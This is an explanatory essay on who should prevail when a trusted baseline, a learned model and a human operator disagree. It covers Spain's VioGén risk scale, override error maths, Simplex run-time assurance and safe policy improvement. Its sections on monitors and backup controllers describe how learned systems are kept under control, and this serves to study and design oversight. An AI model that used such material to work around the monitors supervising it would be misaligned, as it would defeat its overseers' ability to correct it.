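# Human oversight of AI decision support: when the baseline, the model or the human should prevail

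## Baselines, models and operators: who can have the last word

Human oversight of AI decision support means having a person check, approve or correct what a computer system recommends. Police forces, courts, child-protection agencies and hospitals use systems that rate risks or suggest a course of action, and pilots fly with automation that carries out many actions itself. Most of the time the person and the system agree, so how the work is arranged matters mainly when they disagree, especially where a wrong answer can lead to someone's death or loss of liberty.

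When a woman reports at a Spanish police station that her partner has assaulted her, an officer enters 58 answers about the assault, the man, her own situation and any children. Software multiplies each answer by a fixed weight, adds up the results and places the total in one of five bands, from "not appreciated" to "extreme". Suppose her total is low, but the station has a second program, trained on tens of thousands of earlier reports, that rates her risk as high. The officer has to choose between the two ratings. The possible measures range from a periodic report on the case to locking the man up as a precaution.

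The points scale is a real one, used in VioGén, the Spanish government's system for tracking violence against women by their partners. The second program exists as research by González-Prieto, Brú and colleagues (2021), who compared several learned models with the scale on 44,463 cases from 2016 and 2017 in *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime*. Their best model computes an average profile for each of three groups: women who suffered no further attacks, one or two, or three or more. It then assigns each new case to the profile it most resembles.

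The team designed a score from 0 to 3 that rewards catching the worst cases. The model scored 1.59, and the scale scored 1.18, or 1.28 on a more cautious reading of its bands. The journal version, *Hybrid machine learning methods for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (González Prieto, Bru Espino and colleagues, 2022), reports a gain of up to 25%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because neither method was good at finding the women in most danger. On F1, a standard measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the leading versions of the model scored 0.14 for the highest-risk group, against 0.10 for the scale in its cautious settings. More generally, *Man and machine* (2026), on AI in judicial decisions, finds that learned models are rare in real crime-risk assessment and that the evidence that they beat older methods is mixed. It is therefore not unreasonable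 for an officer to distrust the second program.

The *baseline* is the trusted procedure already in use, such as the points scale in this case or perhaps a simple controller in an aircraft. The *model* is the learned system whose output competes with the baseline's or the person's. The *operator* is the person who receives an automated output and can act on it, such as an officer, judge, doctor or pilot.

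### Five arrangements

A police force can decide in advance how to settle such conflicts. In a *baseline-preferred arrangement*, the woman's low rating stands unless the model meets a stated condition, such as confidence above 95%. In a *model-preferred arrangement*, the high rating stands unless someone makes an *override*, which replaces an automated output with a different decision. The override must meet its own condition, such as a written reason and a sergeant's signature. The force can also treat both ratings as advice and let the officer decide.

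In a *supervisory arrangement*, one party acts while another watches and can step in. The software might assign patrols on its own while an officer follows the cases on a screen. The watcher can also be automatic, such as a simple controller that can take over from a learned one. Finally, in *deferral*, a rule usually based on confidence passes a case from one decision-maker to another.

| Arrangement | Who acts first | Whose output stands in a disagreement | What triggers a change of hands |
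|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline-preferred | The baseline | The baseline's | The model meets a stated condition, such as a confidence threshold |
| Model-preferred | The model | The model's | An override meets a stated condition, such as a recorded reason |
| Human decides on advice | The baseline or the model, as adviser | The operator's | Nothing: every case goes to the operator |
| Supervisory | The party that runs the task, often the model | The acting party's, until the watcher steps in | The watcher notices a fault or a breached limit |
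| Deferral by confidence | The party the rule names, or both at once | The more confident party's, or that of the party the rule sends the case to | Confidence falls below a threshold, or below the other party's |

*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter list of roles for AI: adviser, peer (where the more confident answer can win) and decision-maker under human supervision. Its example of the third is Waymo's robotaxis, which handle ordinary driving while remote staff help in unusual situations. The shorter list suits choosing between one person and one machine, but it leaves out older procedures that people already trust, so the table needs its first two rows.

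The differences between the rows are a matter of degree. A force that prefers its old scale can add a *confidence boost*, which is extra points added to the scale's confidence before comparing it with the model's. Suppose the scale rates the woman's risk as low with 70% confidence, and the model rates it as high with 78% confidence. Without a boost, the force uses the model's rating. A ten-point boost raises the scale's confidence to 80%, so the force uses the scale's rating instead. With a large enough boost, deferral is in effect a baseline-preferred arrangement.

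Control can also shift gradually from the scale to the model across the whole system. González-Prieto and colleagues propose a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves every rating to the scale and 1 leaves every rating to the model. At weights in between, chance decides. For example, if the two ratings are one step apart, a weight of 0.1 gives the model's rating a one in ten chance of being used. The police would start at about 0.1, track repeat attacks, and raise the weight if results improved or return to a lower one if they worsened. Deciding a woman's protection by lottery is odd, but it lets a police force try a new model without relying on it completely.

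### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Policy documents mostly use another vocabulary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual version: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates the first two more exactly, by what happens if the human does nothing. The human is in the loop, as a gate, if no decision is made, and on the loop, as a switch, if the decision goes ahead anyway. A system that waits for approval may look much like one that allows a few seconds for a veto, but the first puts the human in the loop and the second puts the human on it.

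Baum and Laux's distinction between humans "in the loop" and "on the loop" is useful, but it doesn't determine who prevails. An officer who must sign every rating is in the loop whether the force makes the baseline the default, makes the model the default, or leaves the officer free to decide. An operator on the loop has the last word if she can veto at will, but she will seldom have it if a veto requires two signatures and a written justification. Usage also varies. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), "in the loop" means that the human keeps primary decision-making authority, a much stronger condition than having to approve each decision. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case, with no real freedom to refuse, meets Baum and Laux's definition but not this one.

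People who formally have the last word may have little power in practice. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's institutions, describes a tool that Durham Constabulary in England introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS does not give a rate, and following the tool is not a mistake when the tool is right. In its starker Polish example, an algorithm sorted job-seekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes, which in effect left the decision to the algorithm in their offices.

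Baum and Laux conclude that a person who rubber-stamps every case is in the loop but is not an overseer. It seems safer to describe a system by the columns of the table, and then to check how often the operator's answer replaces the automated one in practice.

### Names for the errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking other available evidence. For example, an officer might see "low" on the screen and not open the file that contains two earlier complaints.

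Relying too heavily on automated advice produces two kinds of error. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) has clear examples of both from workers who screen calls about possible child abuse. A *commission error* is acting on automated advice that is wrong, as when a worker sees a wrongly high score and sends the case on for investigation. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when the score is wrongly low and the worker closes the case.

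These errors are harder to count than to define, because a person who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, describes a strict method, from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, that counts only the cases where someone first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer.

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failure: rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper on people who avoid algorithms after seeing them err. For example, a doctor might catch a dosing program in one mistake and go back to her own estimates, even though they are wrong more often. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares military cadets with the general public, warns that aversion can do as much harm as automation bias.

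Bias and aversion are tendencies in a person. For single decisions, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) calls accepting incorrect advice *over-reliance* and rejecting correct advice *under-reliance*.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of cases that turn out right. Of a hundred ratings that a model gives with 80% confidence, about eighty should be correct. If only sixty are, the model is overconfident, which Li and colleagues describe as common. A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. For example, a program that calls fair coin tosses with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its calls are useless for predicting the result. Deferral still depends on calibration, because when parties are compared by confidence, an overconfident one will sometimes prevail over one that is more likely to be right.

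### When overrides reduce errors

Telling operators to be more sceptical will probably lead them to reject more wrong outputs and more right ones. Whether this improves decisions overall depends on how many of each they reject and how serious the consequences are.

Take a decision with two possible answers, so that reversing a wrong output always gives the right one. Let the model err in a share *e* of cases. Let the operator override a share *d* of its wrong outputs and a share *f* of its right ones. With no overrides the error rate is *e*. With them, it is the wrong outputs the operator leaves standing plus the right outputs the operator spoils:

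*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is smaller than *e* only if *ed* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, or, rearranged, if

*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases (*e*), and the operator overrides 30% of its wrong outputs (*d*) and 5% of its right ones (*f*). The operator corrects 30 of the 100 wrong outputs but spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, so errors rise from 100 to 115. The operator is six times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, but the break-even ratio is 9 because there are nine times as many right outputs as wrong ones. Overrides reduce errors only when more than half of them are correct, and here only 30 of 75 are.

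The bar rises steeply as models improve, from 4 for a model that errs in 20% of cases to 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. Meanwhile, people may get worse at meeting it. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which participants made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

Some published figures go straight into the rule. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants overrode 35.1% of wrong recommendations and 18.4% of right ones, a ratio of 1.9. The reported accuracies imply a model that erred in a third of cases, for which break-even is 2. Participants fell just short: their accuracy averaged about 66.1%, where accepting every recommendation would have given 66.7%. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI judge for teaching videos, experts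 flagged 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct outputs. Treated as overrides in a two-way decision, those flags would reduce errors only if the tool erred in more than about 18.5% of cases. (They were only flags, and the experts often left their own ratings unchanged.)

The error rate in an experiment therefore affects whether operators improve decisions. Spillner and colleagues made their simulated adviser wrong in 4 cases out of 15, so an operator's ratio had to exceed 2.75 to help. An operator with a ratio of 3 would improve decisions there but make them worse when working with a model that errs one time in ten.

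*Beyond AI advice* (2026) offers a related formula that starts from the operator's own accuracy. If her mistakes are independent of the model's, and she overrides only when she disagrees, then *d*/*f* is her odds of being right unaided multiplied by how many times more likely she is to keep her own view when it is right than when it is wrong. For a model that errs in 10% of cases, an operator who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4, so the second number must exceed 2.25. For one who is right 90% of the time, it need only exceed 1, so she has to be only slightly more likely to keep her view when it is right. Independence is a generous assumption, though, since a case that misleads the model will often mislead the person too.

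All of this requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and in the Spanish case nobody fully knows. González-Prieto and colleagues point out that the police cannot leave women unprotected to see what happens. If a woman rated high-risk gets protection and is not attacked again, either the protection worked or the rating was wrong. This is a form of the *selective labels* problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

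The rule also treats every error as equally bad, and the break-even point moves when one kind of error does more harm than the other. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) builds the harm from each kind of error into the thresholds at which an algorithm should issue a recommendation, and the same can be done for overrides. Correctly raising a low rating prevents a missed danger, while wrongly raising one wastes protection. If a share *e* of the cases rated low are actually high-risk, the break-even point for raising a rating is (1 − *e*)/*e* multiplied by the harm from wasted protection and divided by the harm from a missed danger. If missing a danger is ten times as bad as wasting protection, then at *e* = 10% the break-even point drops from 9 to 0.9. For lowering a high rating, with the same share of errors, it rises from 9 to 90.

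That is the best argument for a *one-way override*, a rule that lets the operator change a rating in one direction only. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes the power of Spanish officers to raise a VioGén score, which reflects a similar concern. But when the bar is below 1, even an officer who raised low ratings at random would clear it. The cut-off between low and high is then in the wrong place, and the force would do better to move it than to rely on officers to correct ratings case by case.

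## The case for letting the trusted baseline prevail

The Spanish police have used VioGén's points scale for more than a decade, but they have no such experience with the learned model that scored better on old cases. On one view, a procedure with a known record should prevail until a new model has proved better in use.

People can favor the old procedure without thinking it is good, because they know more about how it fails. A procedure that has run for years has probably made most of its typical mistakes already, and the people who work with it have had time to adjust. The new model's mistakes haven't appeared yet, and a bad one may go unnoticed for a long time. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) points out that in crop management or clinical tests the outcome of a treatment may take years to appear, so a bad update could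 do damage for all that time. Testing beforehand can't remove the doubt when the standard is very high. Commercial aviation requires proof of safety against any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*), and nobody can fly a new controller for that long to test it.

Supporters of this view have designed ways to use a model while the baseline still determines the final decision, or at least keeps most of the control. This makes the view harder to dismiss than a refusal to use the model at all.

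### A simple controller behind a complex one

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha set out the *Simplex architecture* in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In a dissertation written under Sha, Crenshaw (2008) describes the architecture as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. Engineers can prove that a slow, simple program always sorts correctly, but they can't prove it for a faster, more complicated one. They run the fast one first and allow it only to rearrange the items, not to add, delete or change any. A short routine then checks the order in one pass. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast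 program does, and it would still be correct if a person took the fast program's place.

Steering an aircraft is harder, because a computer often can't tell whether a command is the correct one. It can, however, calculate whether the aircraft would still be recoverable afterwards. Engineers call the general technique *run-time assurance*, and in its Simplex form it works as follows:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
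2. A monitor predicts where the command would lead, and checks whether the simple controller could still recover from there.
3. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the simple controller takes over.
4. The simple controller hands control back once the danger has passed, or after a person has checked what went wrong.

The second step matters most. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a wall, which may already be too close to stop before it hits. A car travelling at speed *v* that can brake at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 20 metres per second, braking at 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres, so the monitor has to switch to the brakes at 25 metres plus a margin.

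A trusted baseline can also supervise a human. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the air force had begun fitting in 2014, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

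The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. To decide when it should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that a rescue with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. One pilot warned that a single false rescue would probably make pilots switch the system off.

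The baseline therefore prevails only in the last moments before the system would otherwise crash, so this caution restricts the complex controller very little. Engineers can also replace the complex controller without repeating the safety proof, because the proof covers only the monitor and the backup. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated, but it should keep the aircraft within the limits of a second controller derived from the Boeing 747, whose control laws had been in use for over 25 years.

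Engineers have since extended the technique to learned controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to deep learning and notes that it was originally meant for testing new controllers safely on critical systems. That purpose fits the case for letting the baseline prevail, because a model can build a record in real use with the baseline as a backup.

Simplex depends on demanding conditions. Hobbs and colleagues accept that the guarantee lapses when the equations behind the monitor's predictions differ significantly from reality. They also want some confidence in the complex controller from the start. The backup has to be different in kind, too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that redundant components can share design faults, which are common in learned systems, and favours backups that use different algorithms or sensors.

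A police risk rating meets none of these conditions. No instrument measures how close a man is to attacking his partner again, and the police have no equivalent of levelling the wings and pulling up. Letting the baseline prevail there requires a statistical guarantee.

### Departing from the baseline only where the data allow it

Courts in Dane County, Wisconsin, have used a points scale called the Public Safety Assessment to advise judges on whom to release before trial. It includes a flag for the risk of a new violent crime. An arrestee over 20 gets 2 points for a current violent charge, 1 for a pending charge and 1 for an earlier conviction, and a total of 4 triggers the flag.

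Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, asked whether the county could improve this rule without risking a worse one. This is difficult because the rule always flags people with 4 points or more and never flags anyone with fewer. The records therefore never show what would have happened to someone with 5 points and no flag. Statisticians can fit many different models to the same records, and those models will give different predictions for exactly these cases.

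Their answer is to plan for the worst of them. They first assume that effects do not change too sharply from one score to the next. This gives a range of possible results for each recommendation that the court never tried. For each candidate rule they then work out the average outcome at the worst end of the range, and choose the rule whose worst case is best:

safe rule = the *π* that maximises min *V*(*π*, *m*), with the minimum taken over all *m* in *M*

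Here *π* is a candidate rule, *m* is one possible account of how arrestees would behave under each recommendation, *M* contains every account that fits both the records and the assumption, and *V* is the average value of the outcomes. The records show the outcomes under the existing rule, so its worst case is its actual value. The method therefore selects a new rule only if that rule's worst case is at least as good, and otherwise keeps the existing one.

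Ben-Michael and colleagues illustrate this with an invented population in which a treatment would help everyone, but the baseline gives it only to people who score 10 or higher. The safe rule lowers the cutoff only to 4, because below that the data cannot rule out that the treatment does harm. This raises average welfare by 2.5%, whereas treating everyone would have raised it by 4.2%.

The Dane County data covered 1,891 first arrests from an experiment in which one judge saw the assessment in a random half of cases. New violent crimes followed 109 of these arrests. The result depended on how much worse a new violent crime is than an unnecessary flag. If it is between 1 and 11 times as bad, the safe rule raises the threshold from 4 points to 6, which would remove 95% of the flags. At 11 times or more, the method keeps the existing threshold.

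The figure of 11 arises because the analysis treats the cost of a flag as certain and its benefit as largely unknown. Removing flags therefore looks safe unless the crimes they might prevent are given too much weight. Many people would probably rate a violent crime as more than 11 times as bad as a warning on a judge's screen (although the warning may also help to put someone in jail), and for them the method recommends no change. When the team instead assigned the cost to the judge's decision to demand cash bail, they found no safe improvement at any level of statistical confidence above zero. The assessment had too little effect on the judge and the defendants for the data to distinguish a better rule from noise. The overall recommendation on bail also stayed the same.

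"Safe" here means safe at 80% confidence, which accepts up to a one in five chance that the new rule is worse. The guarantee also fails if the assumption about neighbouring scores is wrong, and the team set the permitted change by a rule of thumb.

Laroche and colleagues apply similar caution to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Their method, *baseline bootstrapping*, counts how often each action appears in the records for each situation. Where the count falls below a threshold, the program copies the baseline's probability of taking that action and optimises only among the other actions.

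Suppose doctors have treated 100 similar patients, 50 with drug A, 30 with drug B and 20 with drug C, and the threshold is 25 patients per drug. Drug C is below the threshold, so the new policy keeps giving it to 20% of patients. The other 80% all receive whichever of A and B has the better estimated results. With high probability, the new policy will be at most slightly worse than the old one. Halving the tolerated loss in performance requires roughly four times as many records for each drug.

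Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may give a rarely used action less weight than the baseline does, but never more. It could therefore prescribe drug C less often when its few results look bad, instead of keeping to the old rate. The variant loses the mathematical guarantee, but in their experiments it was even safer and mostly performed better. All the experiments were simulations, using small artificial worlds and a navigation task. In the main tests, they generated random datasets 100,000 times, and their methods beat the existing ones both on average and in the worst 1% of results.

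A hospital's baseline is usually its doctors' habits rather than a written policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) shows that the guarantee can still hold when the program estimates the baseline from the records, with little loss of performance in the paper's tests.

### Handing over control in steps

Both statistical methods use past records to set how far to depart from the baseline. The plan for Spain's police ratings is instead to give the model a little control and observe the results.

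González-Prieto and colleagues code the ratings as No (0), Low (1) and High (2). Let *B* be the baseline's rating, *M* the model's, and *μ* the model's weight. The final rating is

*R* = *B* + sign(*M* − *B*) × *X*, where *X* ~ Binomial(|*M* − *B*|, *μ*)

The system starts from the baseline's rating and counts the steps to the model's. For each step, it tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability *μ*, and each head moves the rating one step towards the model's. If the two ratings agree, the rating does not change.

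Take a woman whom the baseline rates No and the model rates High, with *μ* = 0.1. The system tosses two coins. Both come up tails with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and her rating stays at No. Exactly one comes up heads with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, which makes it Low. Both come up heads with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and only then is her rating High. Her chances change with the weight:

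| *μ* | No | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.651 | 12% | 45% | 42% |

The mixture is least likely to adopt the model's rating in full where the two ratings differ most. This protects the police from wild errors by the model, but a correct warning about a woman whom the scale has missed completely will almost never take full effect at the start. The formula also allows the model to lower a High rating. A police force that worried mainly about missed danger could apply the coin tosses only to increases, although González-Prieto and colleagues do not propose this.

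To choose the weight, they compared gains in protection with wasted effort. Their "police protection" score adds three numbers: the share of women rated No who suffered no further attack, the F1 score for the Low group, and the share of the worst-hit women whom the method rated High. Rating everyone High would catch all the worst cases, so a second index counts ratings that turned out too high. This index depends on how much more work high-risk surveillance creates than low-risk surveillance. Giving the model more weight reduces waste when that extra work is small and increases waste slightly when it is large.

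In the paper's worked example, the police accept a 4% rise in the second index, from 0.14 to 0.1456. This allows a weight of 0.651, which raises the protection score by 13%, from 1.31 to 1.485. The paper calls the rise in the index an extra investment of 4% in resources, but the police budget wouldn't necessarily rise by 4%, because the index measures only unnecessary protection.

The gain also depends on the choice of baseline score. The 1.31 apparently rests on the same cautious reading of the scale's bands that gives 1.28 elsewhere in the paper, and the paper does not explain the difference. A score of 1.485 is a gain of 16% over 1.28 and of 26% over the 1.18 used in the main comparison. The model's headline score of 1.59 should also be discounted, because it is an average from within the training data, taken after the team had tuned the model to maximise that score. On the third of cases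 that the team held back for testing, versions of the model chosen by another measure scored between 1.35 and 1.48.

All these figures come from a test on past cases, and the hand-over is a proposal. The test may also have favoured the model. The police had acted on the scale's ratings but not the model's, so successful protection made some of the scale's correct High ratings look like errors.

More recent proposals give AI authority over kinds of action instead of a share of the decisions. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, would keep a core of fixed clinical rules and let an AI assistant gain authority around it at three levels. At first, the assistant only compares the rules' output with the patient's circumstances and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Once it has proved reliable, it may suggest alternatives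 and set priorities, subject to human review. It may act directly only after convincing evidence of safe behaviour, in a few defined uses and under continued supervision. The framework is conceptual, and all three authors list a company, healthPrecision, as an affiliation.

The first level produces limited evidence, though it appears almost free of risk. If staff act on an alert and the patient stays well, nobody knows whether the alert was right. A hospital can find out whether doctors agree with the assistant, but that doesn't show whether patients do better when the assistant has more say.

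Authority can also vary with conditions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex-style loop in which the learned controller may act only while the assumptions behind its safety case hold. A self-driving car might then use its learned controller in dry daylight and switch to the baseline in fog. This seems more sensible than approving the learned controller once for all conditions, provided that a monitor can detect the fog.

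### Objections

The most obvious objection is that the baseline may itself do harm. Engineers reply, fairly convincingly, that the baseline must also meet safety conditions before it can act. Auto GCAS could kill a pilot if a faulty navigation unit led it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground, so it does not act when a system it relies on has failed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) go further in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Instead of requiring proof in advance that the baseline is safe, they use checks while the system runs. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevent collisions in groups of F-16s even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

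The reply is much weaker for risk ratings. VioGén's designers set the boundaries between its bands so that the share of cases in each matched the shares in a pilot study, where experts had sorted the cases by judgement. González-Prieto and colleagues credit the system with an outstanding reduction in reported crimes, but the police have no control group to confirm it. The 747's control laws have a clear record because a loss of control is obvious, whereas nobody knows how many attacks the points scale has prevented, despite its long use. A guarantee to do no worse than such a baseline may be of little value. Ben-Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that their version holds only on average, so a rule that is safe for arrestees as a whole could still make things worse for a particular group.

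Caution also delays gains, and where the model is better, people die or go to jail in the meantime who otherwise would not. At a weight of 0.1, the police would forgo nine-tenths of the model's benefit in cases where the ratings are one step apart. Better methods can reduce this loss. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) describes a program that may depart from the baseline a little where it is fairly uncertain and a lot where it is nearly sure, instead of sharply dividing actions into those with enough data and those without. The method keeps a guarantee and performed significantly better in the paper's tests. Similarly, in control engineering, *Synergistic Simplex* cites a version in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one, which makes unnecessary takeovers rarer.

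These improvements help least when a mistake would do the most harm. In Dane County, the method fell back on the old rule when violent crime was given a heavy weight, because any doubt about a very bad outcome then outweighed a probable gain. A police force that applied the same reasoning to women at risk of murder might never replace its risk scale, however good the model was. The only remedy is to collect better evidence, which past records can't fully provide because the baseline shaped them.

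The lottery in the Spanish plan can be defended because random assignment allows a fair comparison of the two ratings without leaving any group of women unprotected. The objection to it is serious, since two women with identical answers could leave the same police station with different protection purely by chance. But among women on whom the ratings differ, chance alone decides which rating applies, so a later difference in attacks between the groups reflects the ratings rather than differences between the women. Dane County's fixed rule did not allow this comparison, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to rely on assumptions.

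González-Prieto and colleagues do not use this. Their plan tracks only the overall rate of repeat attacks. Suppose the ratings are one step apart for 10,000 women a year, that 20% of them suffer another attack under the scale's rating, and that the model's rating would cut this to 18%. At a weight of 0.1, the overall rate among these women would fall from 20% to 19.8%, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between years. Comparing the 1,000 women who received the model's rating with the other 9,000 is much more informative, but chance alone could still produce a gap of about 2.6 percentage points either way. At a weight of 0.5, chance could produce a gap of only about 1.6 points, so a two-point difference would probably show.

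A very small weight therefore exposes women to the lottery without teaching the police much. If the police use a lottery at all, they should record every draw, choose a weight large enough for them to get an answer within a year or two, and stop drawing lots once they have it.

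## The case for letting the model prevail

When a police force requires officers to follow a rating unless they can justify an exception, it assumes that most exceptions would be mistakes. Psychologists have defended this assumption since the 1950s. They argue that statistical rules predict at least as well as experts in most comparisons, and that experts who are allowed to adjust a rule do so too often. Organisations should therefore make overrides rare and difficult.

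Most of the evidence comes from formulas no more complicated than VioGén's points scale. It is good evidence for preferring a tested formula to an expert's judgement, but much weaker evidence for preferring a new learned model to either.

### Formulas against experts

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which Illinois prisoners would commit further crimes after release. He scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 factors in their favour committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

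Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes Burgess's comparison of this method with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists, using 1,000 men. The formula's predictions of success were right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Its predictions of failure were right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. It therefore barely beat the better psychiatrist on success and only tied with the better one on failure. But it gave an answer for every man, while the psychiatrists could say "uncertain", and using it required only addition.

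In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 comparisons of "clinical" prediction, in which an expert weighs the information mentally, with "statistical" prediction, in which a fixed rule relies on how similar cases turned out. The rules did at least as well as the experts in practically all of them. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, drew on nearly 100 studies and reached much the same conclusion.

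In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published the best-known count, which covered 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly better in 63, the expert in 8, and the two were about level in the other 65. Recht gives the margin for a clear win as five percentage points, but Grove and colleagues used about nine or ten. Recht also cites a 2006 analysis of 48 predictions, in which 52% favoured the formula and 10% the expert.

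Many of the results counted as "at least as well" are therefore ties. A tie is a reason to use the formula if it costs less than an expert's time, but not to forbid overrides, because an expert can still catch mistakes made by an equally accurate formula.

The evidence for formulas looks weaker in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes from a few studies that rules are rarely better than doctors. Rules that missed fewer sick patients did not also classify more people as disease-free. Doctors may be better at diagnosis than at forecasting because they can examine the patient and often learn within days whether they were right.

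The track record of old formulas also doesn't show that new models are accurate. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reviewed 38 studies and rated 31 at high risk of bias. Only three studies had tested a model on data from another place or period. Half of the models had fewer than ten violent cases per variable, although guidelines recommend more than 20, so many may have fitted chance patterns in their data.

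Recht thinks that formulas win almost by definition once people judge forecasts by their average success. Take a group of defendants whose recorded data are identical, and let *q* be the share who will miss their court date. If a forecaster gives each of them a probability *p*, and the penalty is the squared error, the average penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

The average penalty is smallest when *p* = *q*, so the best forecast is the group's rate. If 30% miss court, a forecast of 30% for everyone has an average penalty of 0.21. If an expert instead gives half the group 10% and the other half 50%, based on impressions that turn out not to predict who misses court, her average penalty is 0.25.

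The proof assumes that the formula's estimate of the group's rate is roughly right and that the expert knows nothing relevant beyond the recorded data. An expert who knows a relevant fact missing from the data can be more accurate than the formula.

### The broken leg

In a *broken-leg case*, a formula gives the wrong answer because it leaves out a rare, decisive fact. Meehl's example is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A formula predicts that he will go this Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should override the formula.

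Defenders of the formula accept this, but they still limit overrides because many facts are relevant without being decisive. Suppose that over 1,000 Fridays the formula is wrong 100 times, five of them because of a broken leg. A friend who overrides it only on those five Fridays reduces the errors to 95. Now suppose the friend also overrides it on 40 Fridays when the professor has a headache, which reduces his attendance from 90% to 70%. The professor still goes on 28 of those Fridays, so the friend adds 28 errors and corrects only 12, which raises the total to 111.

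Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported this pattern in 1989. Clinicians who were free to depart from a formula found too many exceptions, and their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. The paper suggested that more cautious clinicians might gain an advantage over the formula, but added that nobody had studied this adequately. (Researchers have since studied overrides by judges, caseworkers and managers in real work.)

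Meehl proposed tracking how often an expert has been right when she felt that a case was different, and ignoring her if the formula did better. He ended his book by warning that "always the actuary will have the final word." The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further. They contend that experts would sometimes do better to have a clever eight-year-old apply a simple formula to their cases, and then follow the result.

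*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an indication of how often broken legs occur in practice. The team examined more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they generated every simple decision tree that fitted the decisions well, then looked for decisions that none of the trees could reproduce. These made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases. The team read the files for a sample of them, and every one involved an error in the data, a charge from outside the county that the data left out, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned at the hearing.

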